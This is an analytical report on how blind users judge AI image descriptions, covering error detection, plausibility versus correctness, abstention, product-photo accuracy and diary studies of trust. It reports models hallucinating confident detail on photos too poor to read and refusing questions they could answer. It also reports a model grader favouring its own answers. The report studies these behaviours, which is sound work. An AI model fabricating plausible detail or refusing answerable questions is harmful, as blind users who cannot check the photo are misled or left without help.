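- False-alarm rate: 0.83 ÷ (0.83 + 21.83) = 0.04, and z of the unrounded rate is about −1.79.
- d′ = −0.09 + 1.79 = 1.7
- c = −½ × (−0.09 − 1.79) = 0.9

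A d′ of zero would mean that participants could not tell wrong labels from right ones. A d′ of 1.7 implies that someone who heard one wrong label and one right label together could pick out the wrong one almost nine times in ten. The positive c means that participants leaned towards accepting labels. The sign may be reversed in other studies, because it depends on what counts as the signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a paper on combining human and AI judgments, treats correct advice as the signal, so a tendency to accept gives a negative c there.

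Leaning towards acceptance may have been reasonable, since most of the labels were right. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the same theory to people checking an AI's work. They give a formula for the best threshold, based on how common errors are and how much the user loses by missing one or by rejecting something true. If both mistakes are equally bad, the best c for the grocery task is about 0.7. At that threshold, participants would have judged about 301 of the 354 labels correctly. They actually judged 300 correctly, so a different threshold would have gained them almost nothing. Accepting every label would have given 272 correct judgments.

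Suppose a wrong label matters ten times as much as a right one, as it might for someone with an allergy. The best c becomes about −0.65, a bias towards rejecting labels. With that bias and the same evidence, the participants would catch about 93% of errors but also reject about 42% of correct labels. Peh and colleagues define over-reliance as accepting too readily for the stakes. By that definition, the participants' nearly ideal behaviour in the experiment would be over-reliance if they were checking whether a snack contained nuts.

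*Beyond Being Accurate* attributes blind users' difficulty to systems that give them no accessible way to detect mistakes, rather than to poor judgment. The calculation supports this when little is at stake. Participants made good use of what they could feel, and they missed errors mainly because they could not feel enough. Telling them to be more careful would shift their threshold and cause more false alarms. Improving d′ requires new evidence, such as a second photo of the part of the can where "Diet" is printed.

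The 2017 experiment on tweets included no correct captions that sounded wrong, so it can't separate sensitivity from bias. Negative wording may have helped people recognize errors, or it may only have made them more willing to doubt anything odd. Peh and colleagues recommend mixing true but surprising statements with the errors, because people can do well on a test that counts only caught errors by suspecting everything.

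### How far to trust the 1.7

Both figures pool data from 12 people. Stanislaw and Todorov advise pooling only when people have similar sensitivity and bias, but detection rates varied widely here (standard deviation 0.32), which suggests that these people did not. Separate calculations for each person would be better, but the group produced only ten false alarms, so several participants must have had none or one, and z is infinite for a rate of zero. Adding half a trial to each count and one to each total before calculating the rates would avoid infinite values, but with about seven errors per person, it would noticeably affect the answer.

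The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong labels as among right ones. The certainty ratings allow a rough check. If every hesitant acceptance counted as a rejection, participants would have caught about 55% of the errors and rejected about 13% of the correct labels, which gives a d′ of about 1.2. This recount lowers the threshold for rejecting a label, which should leave d′ unchanged if the assumption holds. Since d′ drops, the assumption is probably wrong. A mixture of obvious and subtle errors would explain the drop. Tomatoes announced as broth arouse strong suspicion and Diet Coke announced as Coke arouses none, so suspicion varies more among wrong labels than among right ones. The trade-off for the person with the allergy therefore looks worse than the simple formula implies, because a lower threshold will not catch an error that arouses no suspicion.

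### Advantages the participants had

Participants knew all 15 product names in advance, and each product came up once per round, so hearing "apricot" twice in one round meant that one of the labels was wrong. One woman caught an error with the LaCroix cans this way, saying, "I didn't recognize a mistake until the second similar object appeared." At home, a person may own two cans of the same flavour, or one can of a flavour they have forgotten buying, so a repeated label doesn't prove an error. The experiment also limited both the products and the app's answers to the 15 names, though one participant found it hard to remember them all.

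Some participants could also use their eyes. A legally blind woman said she judged the labels by sight as well as by texture. Someone who can tell a red can from a silver one has a clue for distinguishing Coke from Diet Coke that a totally blind person lacks. The paper does not give separate detection rates by level of vision, so the effect of partial sight is unknown, but it could be large. For example, if the four legally blind participants had caught 80% of their errors, the other eight would have averaged only about 33%, given the overall rate of 49%. The overall rate may therefore be too high for people with no sight.

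Hong and Kacorri list the staged setting and the single session as limitations. Participants usually sat at a table with the products beside them, which limited the lighting, backgrounds and camera positions they could try. Someone who uses an app for months may learn which products it confuses, particularly if other people correct the mistakes, but thirty trials without correction could not show this.

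URCam's recognizer is out of date. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared older captioning models with recent multimodal ones on photos of complex social scenes. The older models often failed to detect relevant objects, while the recent ones detected them accurately in most cases. The study did not test groceries, but a current app would very likely make fewer errors than URCam, which was wrong one time in four.

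Signal detection theory predicts that users would catch a smaller share of the app's errors if it made fewer of them and the evidence stayed the same, because doubting a description is less often right when errors are rare. If d′ is 1.7, the app is right 98% of the time, and believing an error is as bad as doubting a correct description, a user who wanted to make as few wrong judgments as possible would catch only about 7% of the errors. The user would still be better off overall. This is an extrapolation from a simple model, but it shows why the 0.49 can't be assumed to hold for a more accurate app.

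### When nobody asks for a judgment

In the interviews before the task, participants described a different routine. They said they never checked the output in nine of the 20 pairings of person and app, and checked occasionally in five, rarely in three and very rarely in one. Yet in 16 pairings they agreed or strongly agreed that they cared about misrecognitions. They worried most about bills, banknotes, expiry dates and other important numbers. One woman pointed out that she could get sick if an app misread an expiry date.

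In six pairings, participants did not check because they thought errors were easy to notice, especially in text, where a misreading often makes no sense. Some were also lenient about what counts as correct. One man said that Seeing AI sometimes gets the name of a canned soup wrong, but "I don't consider it wrong enough to call it wrong". The researchers would have counted that label as an error in the experiment. Others knew they could miss errors. "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know," said the legally blind woman who had used her sight in the task, and another woman recalled sighted people finding mistakes she had missed.

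People most often checked because they doubted a single answer, and they did so by taking another photo or, in one case, trying a second app. Participants missed 44 errors in the experiment, and in roughly 37 of those cases they had felt certain or very certain. Checking only when in doubt would therefore have led them to look again at only about seven.

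## Plausible without the image, wrong against it: long answers to visual questions

In the grocery task, people could feel the can and had only a short label to judge. Users of newer apps often have to judge several sentences about something they can't feel, such as the date on a packet. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, asked blind people how believable they found such answers, and sighted people who could see the photos how correct the answers were. The blind evaluators found the answers believable whether a person or a model had written them, but the sighted evaluators rated one model's answers as significantly less correct than the rest.

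### From two words to a paragraph

The questions came from VizWiz, a collection of more than 30,000 photos that blind people took with their phones, each with a question they recorded aloud. Ten crowdworkers had answered each question, usually in one or two words. Huh and colleagues selected 600 questions, 150 of each of four types: identifying an object, describing something such as its colour, reading text, and everything else. They kept the blurred and dark photos.

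They then collected seven longer answers to each question, 4,200 in all, and named the dataset VizWiz-LF (for "long-form"). One answer came from a group of 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people, who spent about four minutes on each question. The other six came from AI models: GPT-4V (an early version of GPT-4 that accepted images), Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, LLaVA, Qwen-VL-Chat, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. All six are now long out of date. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, the human answers 41 and Gemini's 16.

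### Who rated what

Twenty blind and 20 sighted people evaluated answers from GPT-4V, Gemini and the experts. The blind evaluators were 21 to 75 years old. Sixteen were totally blind and four legally blind. The researchers divided the evaluation into four conditions:

| | Without the image | With the image or a substitute |
|---|---|---|
| **Blind evaluators** | Rated plausibility | Rated plausibility, with a short text description of the photo |
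| **Sighted evaluators** | Rated plausibility | Rated correctness, with the photo |

Plausibility meant how likely the answer was to be correct, and correctness meant how correct the information was given the image. Crowdworkers wrote the text descriptions. VizWiz has five for each photo, and the researchers removed spam and then picked one at random.

In a 90-minute video call, each evaluator ranked the three sources' answers to 12 questions, then rated 36 answers, each to a different question. They rated each answer "not", "partially" or "very" for plausibility or correctness, and for relevance, helpfulness and fluency.

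The measure of actual accuracy is weaker here than in the grocery task. The paper reports correctness ratings for 360 answers, exactly the number ten people would produce by rating 36 each. So it seems that only one sighted person judged each answer and that nobody measured how often two would have disagreed.

### High plausibility for every source

Blind evaluators gave the answers an average plausibility of 0.84 out of 1 (standard deviation 0.28). The scale probably counted "not" plausible as 0, "partially" as 0.5 and "very" as 1. If so, and if the standard deviation describes individual ratings, the evaluators rated about 73% of the answers very plausible, 22% partially plausible and 5% not plausible.

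Huh and colleagues show the sighted correctness ratings in a chart without printing the values, and they don't separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They do report that sighted evaluators who saw the image rated Gemini significantly lower than GPT-4V and the experts for both correctness and helpfulness, and that these evaluators blamed incorrect information. The nearest printed figures come from an automated check, in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the crowdworkers' short one:

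| Source | Plausibility to blind evaluators | Correctness to sighted evaluators with the image | Automated accuracy score, all 600 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | High | Significantly above Gemini | 0.68 |
| Experts | High | Significantly above Gemini | 0.60 |
| Gemini | High | Significantly below the other two | 0.46 |

The automated score is only a rough guide. It correlated with the sighted correctness ratings at between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the reference answer, and it was lower for the experts than for GPT-4V. Still, both the score and the sighted ratings indicate that many of Gemini's answers were wrong. If each source supplied a third of the rated answers, blind evaluators would have rated only about one in seven of Gemini's answers "not plausible", even if every such rating went to Gemini.

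### Detail and doubt

In interviews afterwards, blind evaluators said that extensive detail made the answers from GPT-4V and the experts seem more correct. In a smaller survey by the same researchers, eight blind people likewise rated the experts' long answers as more plausible than the crowdworkers' short ones, at 2.68 against 2.38 out of 3. The experts' answers may have been better, but these evaluators had no photo to check them against.

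All else being equal, a longer answer is less likely to be entirely true, because each added detail could be wrong. Trusting detail is still reasonable when a person wrote the answer, since someone who mentions the small print on a tube has probably seen the tube clearly. But a model can produce the same kind of detail from a photo that shows almost nothing.

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of detail that supports a wrong answer. A model had to choose the time of day in a photo and picked noon, when the right answer was afternoon. Its explanation mentioned a clock on a building and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak, but left out the time on the clock, which would have settled the question. The paper also used software to score how well explanations fit common sense. Across three models and three sets of questions, explanations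 of right answers scored only 0.011 higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, than explanations of wrong ones. On VizWiz questions, explanations of right answers scored slightly lower. Plausibility, at least as this software measured it, was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Blind evaluators trusted Gemini despite its short answers, partly because it left out warnings about image quality that would often have been justified. GPT-4V and the experts often expressed uncertainty because a photo was poor, and evaluators told Huh and colleagues that this affected their trust. GPT-4V commented on image quality in 56% of its answers to answerable questions and 67% of its answers to unanswerable ones, while Gemini did so in about 5% of each. Sighted people may respond similarly. In a workshop described in *Trust in Vision-Language Models* (2025), participants found GPT-4o's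 answers more believable, even when incorrect, than those of a more cautious model that often declined to guess.

One photo in VizWiz-LF shows a package of non-dairy cheese, and the person who took it wanted to know the expiry date. GPT-4V answered that the image was too blurry to read, and the expert answered that the date was not visible. Gemini gave the date as "06 05 2023". The photo comes from a dataset published in 2018, so the person who asked would probably have found a 2023 expiry date oddly late for cheese. An evaluator in 2024 would not have had that clue. The study's evaluators were judging answers to other people's questions, about objects they had never held, which may have made errors harder for them to notice than for the people who asked.

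### Comparing plausibility with correctness

The plausibility and correctness ratings use the same three labels, but plausibility is about how likely an answer is to be right, while correctness is about how much of it is right. Subtracting the correctness rating from the plausibility rating of 0.84 therefore doesn't measure over-trust.

Suppose a blind evaluator knows that each of 100 answers has an 80% chance of being entirely right. She might reasonably call all of them "very plausible", for an average of 1. A sighted evaluator marks 80 of them "very correct" and 20 "not correct", for an average of 0.8. The blind evaluator's beliefs were calibrated, so the gap of 0.2 comes entirely from the different labels. This difference in labels could also hide over-trust if blind evaluators were reluctant to choose the top one.

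Comparing the sources with one another is safer because the two scales don't have to match. Sighted evaluators who saw the photos clearly distinguished Gemini from GPT-4V and the experts, while blind evaluators rated all three as highly plausible. This suggests that plausibility does not track correctness well, but the evidence is limited because most plausibility ratings were at the top of a three-point scale, which left little room for differences.

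A direct test would sort the answers into right and wrong and compare their plausibility ratings. Huh and colleagues may have made a similar comparison, since they say that blind evaluators tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did, but they give no figures. Other researchers can't easily calculate the figures, because the data fields listed for the public dataset don't include the evaluators' ratings. The study also provides no detection rate, because no one had to accept or reject an answer.

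### Sighted people without the photo

Huh and colleagues warn against relying on sighted people who can't see the photo as stand-ins for blind users, although they are easier to recruit. Sighted evaluators found wrong answers less plausible than blind evaluators did, and were more tolerant of unnecessary detail. Blind evaluators objected when GPT-4V described a shirt's surroundings to someone who had asked for its colour. They also found remarks about blurry photos repetitive unless these explained why the model had failed to answer.

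If the difference in plausibility is real, a test with sighted people would underestimate how often blind users believe errors. The reason for the difference is unclear. Sighted people may have a better idea of what a phone photo can show and so be quicker to suspect a detail that seems too fine. The procedure could also have contributed. The researchers read the answers aloud to blind evaluators whose screen readers did not work with the spreadsheet, and a calm reading may make an answer seem more reliable than it does on a page.

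Simulated evaluators do not solve the recruitment problem either. *Telling Is Not Seeing* (2026) cites a study that instructed GPT-4o to answer as each of 40 people with low vision. Its agreement with the real people was 0.59 both with a minimal prompt and with information about their vision. Giving it one example of a person's own answers raised agreement to 0.70.

### Questions the photo cannot answer

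Blind photographers can't easily tell whether a photo shows what they are asking about. For 230 of the 600 questions (38%), the crowdworkers' most common response was "unanswerable" or "unsuitable". These questions counted as unanswerable, and the right way to respond to them is to abstain.

One person asked "What tablet size is it?" about a dark, blurred photo. The expert asked for a better picture, and GPT-4V replied that the image was too poor to tell. Huh and colleagues list the other five models' answers as hallucinations. Gemini replied that it was hard to tell but suggested a size 00 capsule, LLaVA called the tablet small and Qwen called it large. BLIP-2 described a 7-inch tablet computer with 128 GB of storage. Someone holding a pill would know that BLIP-2's answer was wrong, but might well believe Gemini's.

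To score abstention, the researchers used GPT-4 to label the purpose of every sentence. An answer counted as an abstention if at least one sentence said that the question could not be answered. Recall is the share of the 230 unanswerable questions on which a source abstained. Precision is the share of its abstentions that were on those questions. The researchers also tried adding an instruction that explained what makes a question unanswerable and told the model to abstain on such questions.

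| Source | Recall | Precision | Recall with the instruction | Precision with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| Experts | 0.57 | 0.68 | – | – |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Gemini | 0.14 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| LLaVA | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The instruction raised every model's recall, which means that much of their failure to abstain came from default behaviour rather than an inability to recognize a bad photo. It also increased needless refusals. GPT-4V abstained on 47% of the 600 questions without the instruction and 56% with it, although only 38% were unanswerable.

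The figure of 0.82 for GPT-4V is doubtful. A breakdown of sentence types elsewhere in the paper implies that GPT-4V abstained on 59% of the unanswerable questions and 38% of the answerable ones. For the other five models, the two sets of figures agree. GPT-4V's total number of abstentions is nearly the same in both sets, but the split between answerable and unanswerable questions differs. If the 59% figure is right, GPT-4V recognized unanswerable questions about as often as the experts did and refused many more questions that it could have answered.

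An abstention on this measure can also contain a guess. When someone asked about shelves of video games, GPT-4V answered that the exact number was not fully discernible, then estimated at least 68. That counts as an abstention, but the listener may remember only the 68. About 64% of GPT-4V's responses to unanswerable questions included a sentence that offered an answer, so many of these responses must have both offered an answer and admitted failure. The score does not measure whether those guesses were right. It also counts refusals as abstentions. GPT-4V answered one question about an expiry date with "Sorry, I can't provide help with that request", which doesn't help a blind user decide whether to take another photo.

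### When "unanswerable" is wrong

The experts spent minutes on each photo, and they may often have been right to answer questions that crowdworkers had labelled unanswerable. When crowdworkers called a question about a cabinet of spices unanswerable, for example, the expert listed the jars with visible labels, including celery salt and oregano. The experts answered 99 of the 230 questions labelled unanswerable, which is why their recall was only 0.57, and declined 61 of the 370 labelled answerable. (These counts imply 73% agreement with the crowdworkers, which matches the experts' accuracy score in the paper, although the text gives 52%.)

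The labels can also penalize a model for a good answer. In an example from the public dataset, someone asked for the name of an item, and GPT-4V called it "Chicken Hot Pot". Six of the ten crowdworkers gave an answer, including "chicken pot" twice and "chicken crockpot" once. But no answer came up more than twice, and "unsuitable" came up three times, so the question counted as unanswerable. GPT-4V was probably right, but its answer counts as a failure to abstain.

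This problem affects later research too. He et al. found that their explanation-quality scores did not separate GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on VizWiz. They attribute this mainly to strict reference answers, which led to valid answers being marked wrong. *Lost in Contrast* (2026), a paper on making models' answers more reliable, still uses the official VizWiz labels to decide when a model should abstain. As models get better at reading poor photos, more of their apparent failures to abstain may be correct answers that the crowdworkers missed.

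Newer tests also show how much abstention depends on the prompt. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested small open models on images with increasing fog. In fog with 7.8 metres of visibility, one model abstained on 85% of questions when the abstention option mentioned that the image was too unclear, but on only 53% when the option was "I don't know". *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) argues that existing tests don't measure whether a model would abstain unprompted, because they explicitly ask models to find unanswerable questions. Huh and colleagues' results without the instruction avoid this objection and are closer to what happens when a blind user simply asks a question.

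### Studies since 2024

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the whole comparison with newer models, blind evaluators and a sighted check of the same answers, though several include parts of it.

In *VideoA11y* (2025), 40 blind and low-vision people rated the accuracy of AI-written video descriptions and preferred them to descriptions by novice human describers. Their ratings measure perceived accuracy, and even that is hard to interpret because 34 of the 40 were legally blind and some participants may have seen part of the videos. Venugopalan and colleagues had sighted people check descriptions against the video, while blind and low-vision people judged whether the descriptions were coherent and engaging. This is a sensible way to evaluate descriptions, but it doesn't test whether blind listeners believe the wrong ones.

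He and colleagues came closer to measuring detection. They showed online workers a question, a model's answer and its explanation, but no image, and asked whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. Some workers also saw a score that combined other models' checks of how many details in the explanation matched the image and how well the explanation ruled out other answers. On one set of questions, the score raised the workers' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. But these workers stood in for blind users, and the researchers leave extensive testing with blind people to future work.

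The closest thing to a repeat with blind people is a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, who had participants flag unreliable claims in newer models' descriptions.

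## How accurate the tools are on product photos taken by blind people

The number of errors a user has to catch depends on the model and the photo. The study of long answers seems to have measured actual accuracy with one sighted rating per answer. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (November 2025) measured it more carefully. Four sighted team members identified the product in each of 1,859 photos taken by blind people, then checked four models' descriptions against their own identifications.

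The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B and Molmo 72B from the Allen Institute for AI. They chose GPT-4.1 because Be My AI, Seeing AI and ChatGPT all ran on GPT-4-class models at the time. But they sent the photos directly to the models with their own instructions, so the results do not measure the accuracy of any particular app.

### Choosing the photos

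The photos came from VizWiz, where five crowdworkers had already captioned each one and noted its faults. The researchers started with 23,431 photos and kept the 14,398 that contained text and that at least three crowdworkers had been able to describe. They then selected 2,599 photos in which at least four crowdworkers saw no fault and 5,432 in which at least four saw a fault. The main faults were blur, rotation and framing that cut off part of the object.

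The researchers then looked for pictures of a single packaged product. They left out clothes, banknotes, books and other things they would have struggled to identify objectively. That left 729 clear photos and 1,696 faulty ones.

The research team did not have the products themselves, so one researcher recorded each product's type, brand and variety using the photo, the crowdworkers' captions and sometimes pictures of packaging found online. A second researcher checked the entry. If they could not settle what the product was, they dropped the photo. They dropped 566 of the faulty photos (a third) and none of the 729 clear ones. The accuracy figures therefore leave out many of the worst photos, for which a model's best response is often to abstain.

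### What counted as correct

A description had to get the product, brand and variety right. The researchers accepted small spelling mistakes and differences such as "soda" for "soft drink", but not "grilled chicken" for "fried chicken". They did not know which model had written which description.

Under this rule, a description could fail because it was incomplete. Given a badly framed photo of a box of Kellogg's Corn Pops, GPT-4.1 described a box of breakfast cereal, "likely corn flakes", and Llama described Kraft macaroni and cheese. Both counted as errors, although the first would mislead a user much less. The paper does not count false and incomplete descriptions separately, so an accuracy of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the descriptions named the wrong product.

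### Accuracy by fault

| Faults in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
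| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| All faulty photos, including 87 with other faults | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 did best overall, but Gemini did slightly better on blurry photos and on photos with all three faults. Some groups are small. In the rotation-only group, one photo changes a model's accuracy by almost two percentage points.

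The researchers also used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each fault. Blur hurt GPT-4.1 and Llama most, framing hurt Gemini most, and rotation hurt Molmo most. Blur lowered GPT-4.1's odds of a correct answer by 94%, from about 65 right answers for each wrong one to less than 4. The drop looks smaller when measured as accuracy, which fell from 98.5% to 78.3%.

A slight movement of the camera can determine whether a model identifies a product correctly. All four models failed on a blurry, sideways photo of a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, with half of the "M" out of frame. Three of the four got it right in a second photo that was just as blurry and sideways but showed the whole "M", though a blind photographer would have had no reason to prefer that photo.

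The errors could also be detailed and believable. Gemini described a blurry photo of a can of Great Value kidney beans as Dole sliced strawberries in syrup, with a picture of strawberries on the label. In a badly framed photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, GPT-4.1 identified the drink as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models identified it as a sugar-free Pepsi. As with the drinks in the grocery experiment, users would not be able to detect the soft-drink errors by touch.

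### Why the average can mislead

GPT-4.1 was right about 1,564 of the 1,859 photos, or 84%. The researchers' mix of photos was 39% clear and 61% faulty, and the model's accuracy will be different for a user with a different mix.

Suppose two people each photograph 100 products. The first takes 90 clear photos and ten with several faults. The second takes 20 clear photos and 80 with several faults. GPT-4.1 was wrong about 1.5% of the clear photos and 30.6% of those with several faults, so the expected numbers of errors are:

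- First person: (90 × 0.015) + (10 × 0.306) = about 4
- Second person: (20 × 0.015) + (80 × 0.306) = about 25

The second person hears more than five times as many errors. If both people base their trust on the published 84% figure, the second will trust the app too much and the first too little. The 98.5% figure for clear photos would mislead the second person even more.

Photo faults probably also affect some users more than others. Some people told the researchers that physical disabilities made it hard to hold a camera steady. They would regularly get worse descriptions without being able to see the blur that caused them.

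### Where sighted checkers disagree

Before marking all 7,436 descriptions, the four researchers marked the same 200 and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Their alpha was 0.859, which is high. If about 70% of the descriptions in that sample were correct, as in the whole set, two researchers disagreed on roughly 6% of them on average. Disagreement was probably rarer on clear photos, but GPT-4.1 was marked wrong on only 1.5% of those, so its exact score of 98.5% still depends on who did the marking.

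Checkers who agree can still be wrong, because two people can make the same wrong guess about a smudged label. Only examining the product itself would show whether they were right. This risk was lower in the grocery experiment because the researchers had supplied the products.

The researchers also assessed only part of each description. For one photo of a box of Honey Nut Cheerios, GPT-4.1 gave the net weight as 595 grams and Gemini as 481 grams. At least one was wrong, but the researchers marked both descriptions correct because the product, brand and variety were right. They could not reliably check expiry dates or ingredient lists from the photos, so the study has no accuracy figure for either, though both are among the things blind users most need to know.

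Crowdworkers disagreed more, and their captions for the same photo varied in whether they identified the product correctly, so the researchers wrote their own answers. The researchers also rejudged rotation because the crowdworkers' notes on it were unreliable. Four people spent more than three months working on the faulty photos.

Software can't yet replace this work. Common automatic scores compare the wording of a description with that of a reference caption, so "Coke Zero" can score well when the can is Diet Coke. Using a model as the judge also has problems. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted single flaws in correct answers to questions about videos and asked seven models to name the type of flaw from a list of 12. The best model, GPT-5.4, included the right type in its two guesses only 52.6% of the time, though in other cases it may have detected a flaw and named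 the wrong type. Left-out evidence was among the hardest flaws for it to identify.

### What users notice

In March 2025, the product study's researchers also surveyed 86 blind people in the United States who regularly used AI to describe images. Two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part. Respondents thought framing and blur affected descriptions most and rotation least, which broadly matches the results for GPT-4.1. But only six people felt very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough after the app told them so. One wrote that, for people blind since birth, "how to deal with photos completely escapes us".

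Respondents rated how often they met five kinds of error, from 1 ("never") to 6 ("very frequently"):

| Kind of error | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Accurate but missing critical information | 3.82 |
| Only partially correct | 3.32 |
| Not accurate | 3.24 |
| Extra incorrect details | 3.01 |
| Completely made up | 2.66 |

These ratings measure perceived accuracy, and their order may depend as much on what people can notice as on what the apps get wrong. Omissions, such as leaving out the name of a lipstick's colour, are usually easier to notice than false details. More than half of the respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person, so they would have missed many false details.

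Some people discovered errors only through their consequences. One learned that an app had named the wrong variety of lotion when someone told them it had left a white cast on their skin. Another became suspicious because a prescription was taking too long to finish, and called the pharmacy. Even so, 39 of the 86 said they would mostly or almost always rely on AI alone to read a medication label, and 32 said the same about checking for allergens.

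The survey and the photo test can't be compared directly. Respondents rated the apps they used at home on their own products, and a rating of 3.24 can't be converted to a percentage.

### Curved labels and other tasks

These tools used to have much more trouble reading text on curved surfaces. *Evaluation and Comparison of Artificial Intelligence Vision Aids* (2021) reports tests of Seeing AI and the OrCam MyEye 1, a camera that clips onto glasses and reads text aloud. Both recognized more than 95% of the text in flat, plain documents, but only 13% to 57% of formatted text on curved surfaces.

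By 2025, GPT-4.1 could name the product in 330 of 334 clear photos of rounded labels without large blocks of text. In faulty photos, it did no worse with rounded labels than with flat ones. Reading everything printed on a product is harder than naming it, though, and one survey respondent complained that their tool would not read all the instructions on eye drop bottles.

Good results on American groceries may not carry over to other things that blind people photograph. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) covers five tasks chosen after a survey of users, including reading Braille from an image. The researchers found that models still needed to improve at Braille, languages other than English and understanding cultural context. They give the example of a blind traveller abroad who gets a wrong description of a street sign because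 the photo is poor or the translation is incomplete. Taking a second photo would help with a poor image but not with an incomplete translation.

### Which newer models have been tested

The newest models with published results on blind people's own images appear to be GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025. *VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 530 videos from visually impaired people and 231 that trained annotators filmed to imitate them. On questions about the videos, GPT-5 scored 62.9 out of 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.8 and the older GPT-4o 56.6.

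GPT-5 graded the answers, including its own. This casts some doubt on its lead, because in the *VIABLE* tests a later model in the same family, GPT-5.4, chose its own answer over the reference answer 94.2% of the time. Some of those answers may have been better, but a sighted person would have to check.

The videos also tested whether a model would warn the user when something blocked the camera. Scores depended on the timing and content of the warning. GPT-5 scored 25.7 out of 100 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.1. A user who gets no warning has little reason to doubt the next description.

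Researchers have tested several 2026 models on other kinds of images. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) tests GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on scientific figures, some of them rotated or blurred. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a general vision test, includes GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It also shows how quickly models have improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the version in the product study, scored between 31% and 64% on three groups of tasks, while its successor, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 63% and 78%.

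No published test on blind people's photos includes these 2026 models or the flagships that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in autumn 2026. Research on assistance for blind people often lags well behind the products. *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance* (2026), for example, still reports on GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Newer models would very likely beat GPT-4.1's 75% on the faulty product photos, but it is hard to guess by how much, partly because VizWiz has been public for years and some of its photos may be in the models' training data. A fair test would need new photos, preferably of products that someone can pick up and read.

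## Trust ratings and coded accuracy in daily use: the diary studies

Nobody asked the people who took the VizWiz photos whether they believed an AI's descriptions of those photos. A diary study can measure both trust and accuracy. Participants use an app in daily life and rate its answers soon after hearing them, and researchers later check the saved answers against the photos. A group at Cornell has run two such studies.

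*Investigating Use Cases of AI-Powered Scene Description Applications* (Gonzalez, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports a diary study in which 16 people used an app built on Microsoft's image-captioning service, which Seeing AI also used. The app returned a caption for each photo but could not read text or answer questions. The study took place before apps such as Be My AI were available. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues followed it with a diary study in late 2024, in which 20 people used VisionPal, a GPT-4o app. Both studies lasted two weeks.

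| | 2024 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Microsoft captioning service | GPT-4o |
| Participants | 16 | 20 |
| Entries analysed | 316 | 551 (446 complete) |
| Mean accuracy of first descriptions | 1.96 out of 3 | 2.91 out of 3 |
| Mean trust | 2.43 out of 4 | 3.76 out of 5 |
| Mean satisfaction | 2.76 out of 5 | 4.13 out of 5 |

Every score went up, but only the satisfaction scores use the same scale in both studies.

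### Scales that changed between the studies

The 2024 trust scale had four options: "not at all", "a little", "somewhat" and "to a great extent". The researchers thought of trust as willingness to act on a description, so they wanted the answers to range from not acting on it to very likely acting on it. The 2026 scale had five options, with "somewhat trustworthy" in the middle and "trustworthy" and "extremely trustworthy" above it.

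To compare the two, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues converted 3.76 out of 5 to 3.07 out of 4. This assumes that the options are evenly spaced, which the wording doesn't support. "Somewhat" is the third option on both scales, but the conversion turns a 3 out of 5 into a 2.5 out of 4.

Counting the answers below "somewhat" avoids this problem. Participants gave such answers for 153 of the 316 captions in the 2024 study (48%), but for only 26 of the 446 complete entries in the 2026 study (6%). Trust was therefore much higher in the later study, though the participants were different people.

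Some low ratings may be missing from the later study, because 105 of the 551 entries were incomplete. *Towards Understanding the Use of MLLM-Enabled Applications for Visual Interpretation* (Gonzalez Penuela, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary analysis of 60 entries, 12 of which had no completed survey. In those cases, the participant had closed the app right after the first description or the connection had failed. Someone who closed the app because of a bad description might well have given it a low score.

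Both studies scored accuracy from 1 to 3, but they used different criteria. In the 2024 study, two researchers scored how well each caption matched what a sighted person would perceive in the photo, giving 1 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 3 if it mostly matched. In the 2026 study, researchers counted hallucinations, giving a description 3 if it had none, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had two or more.

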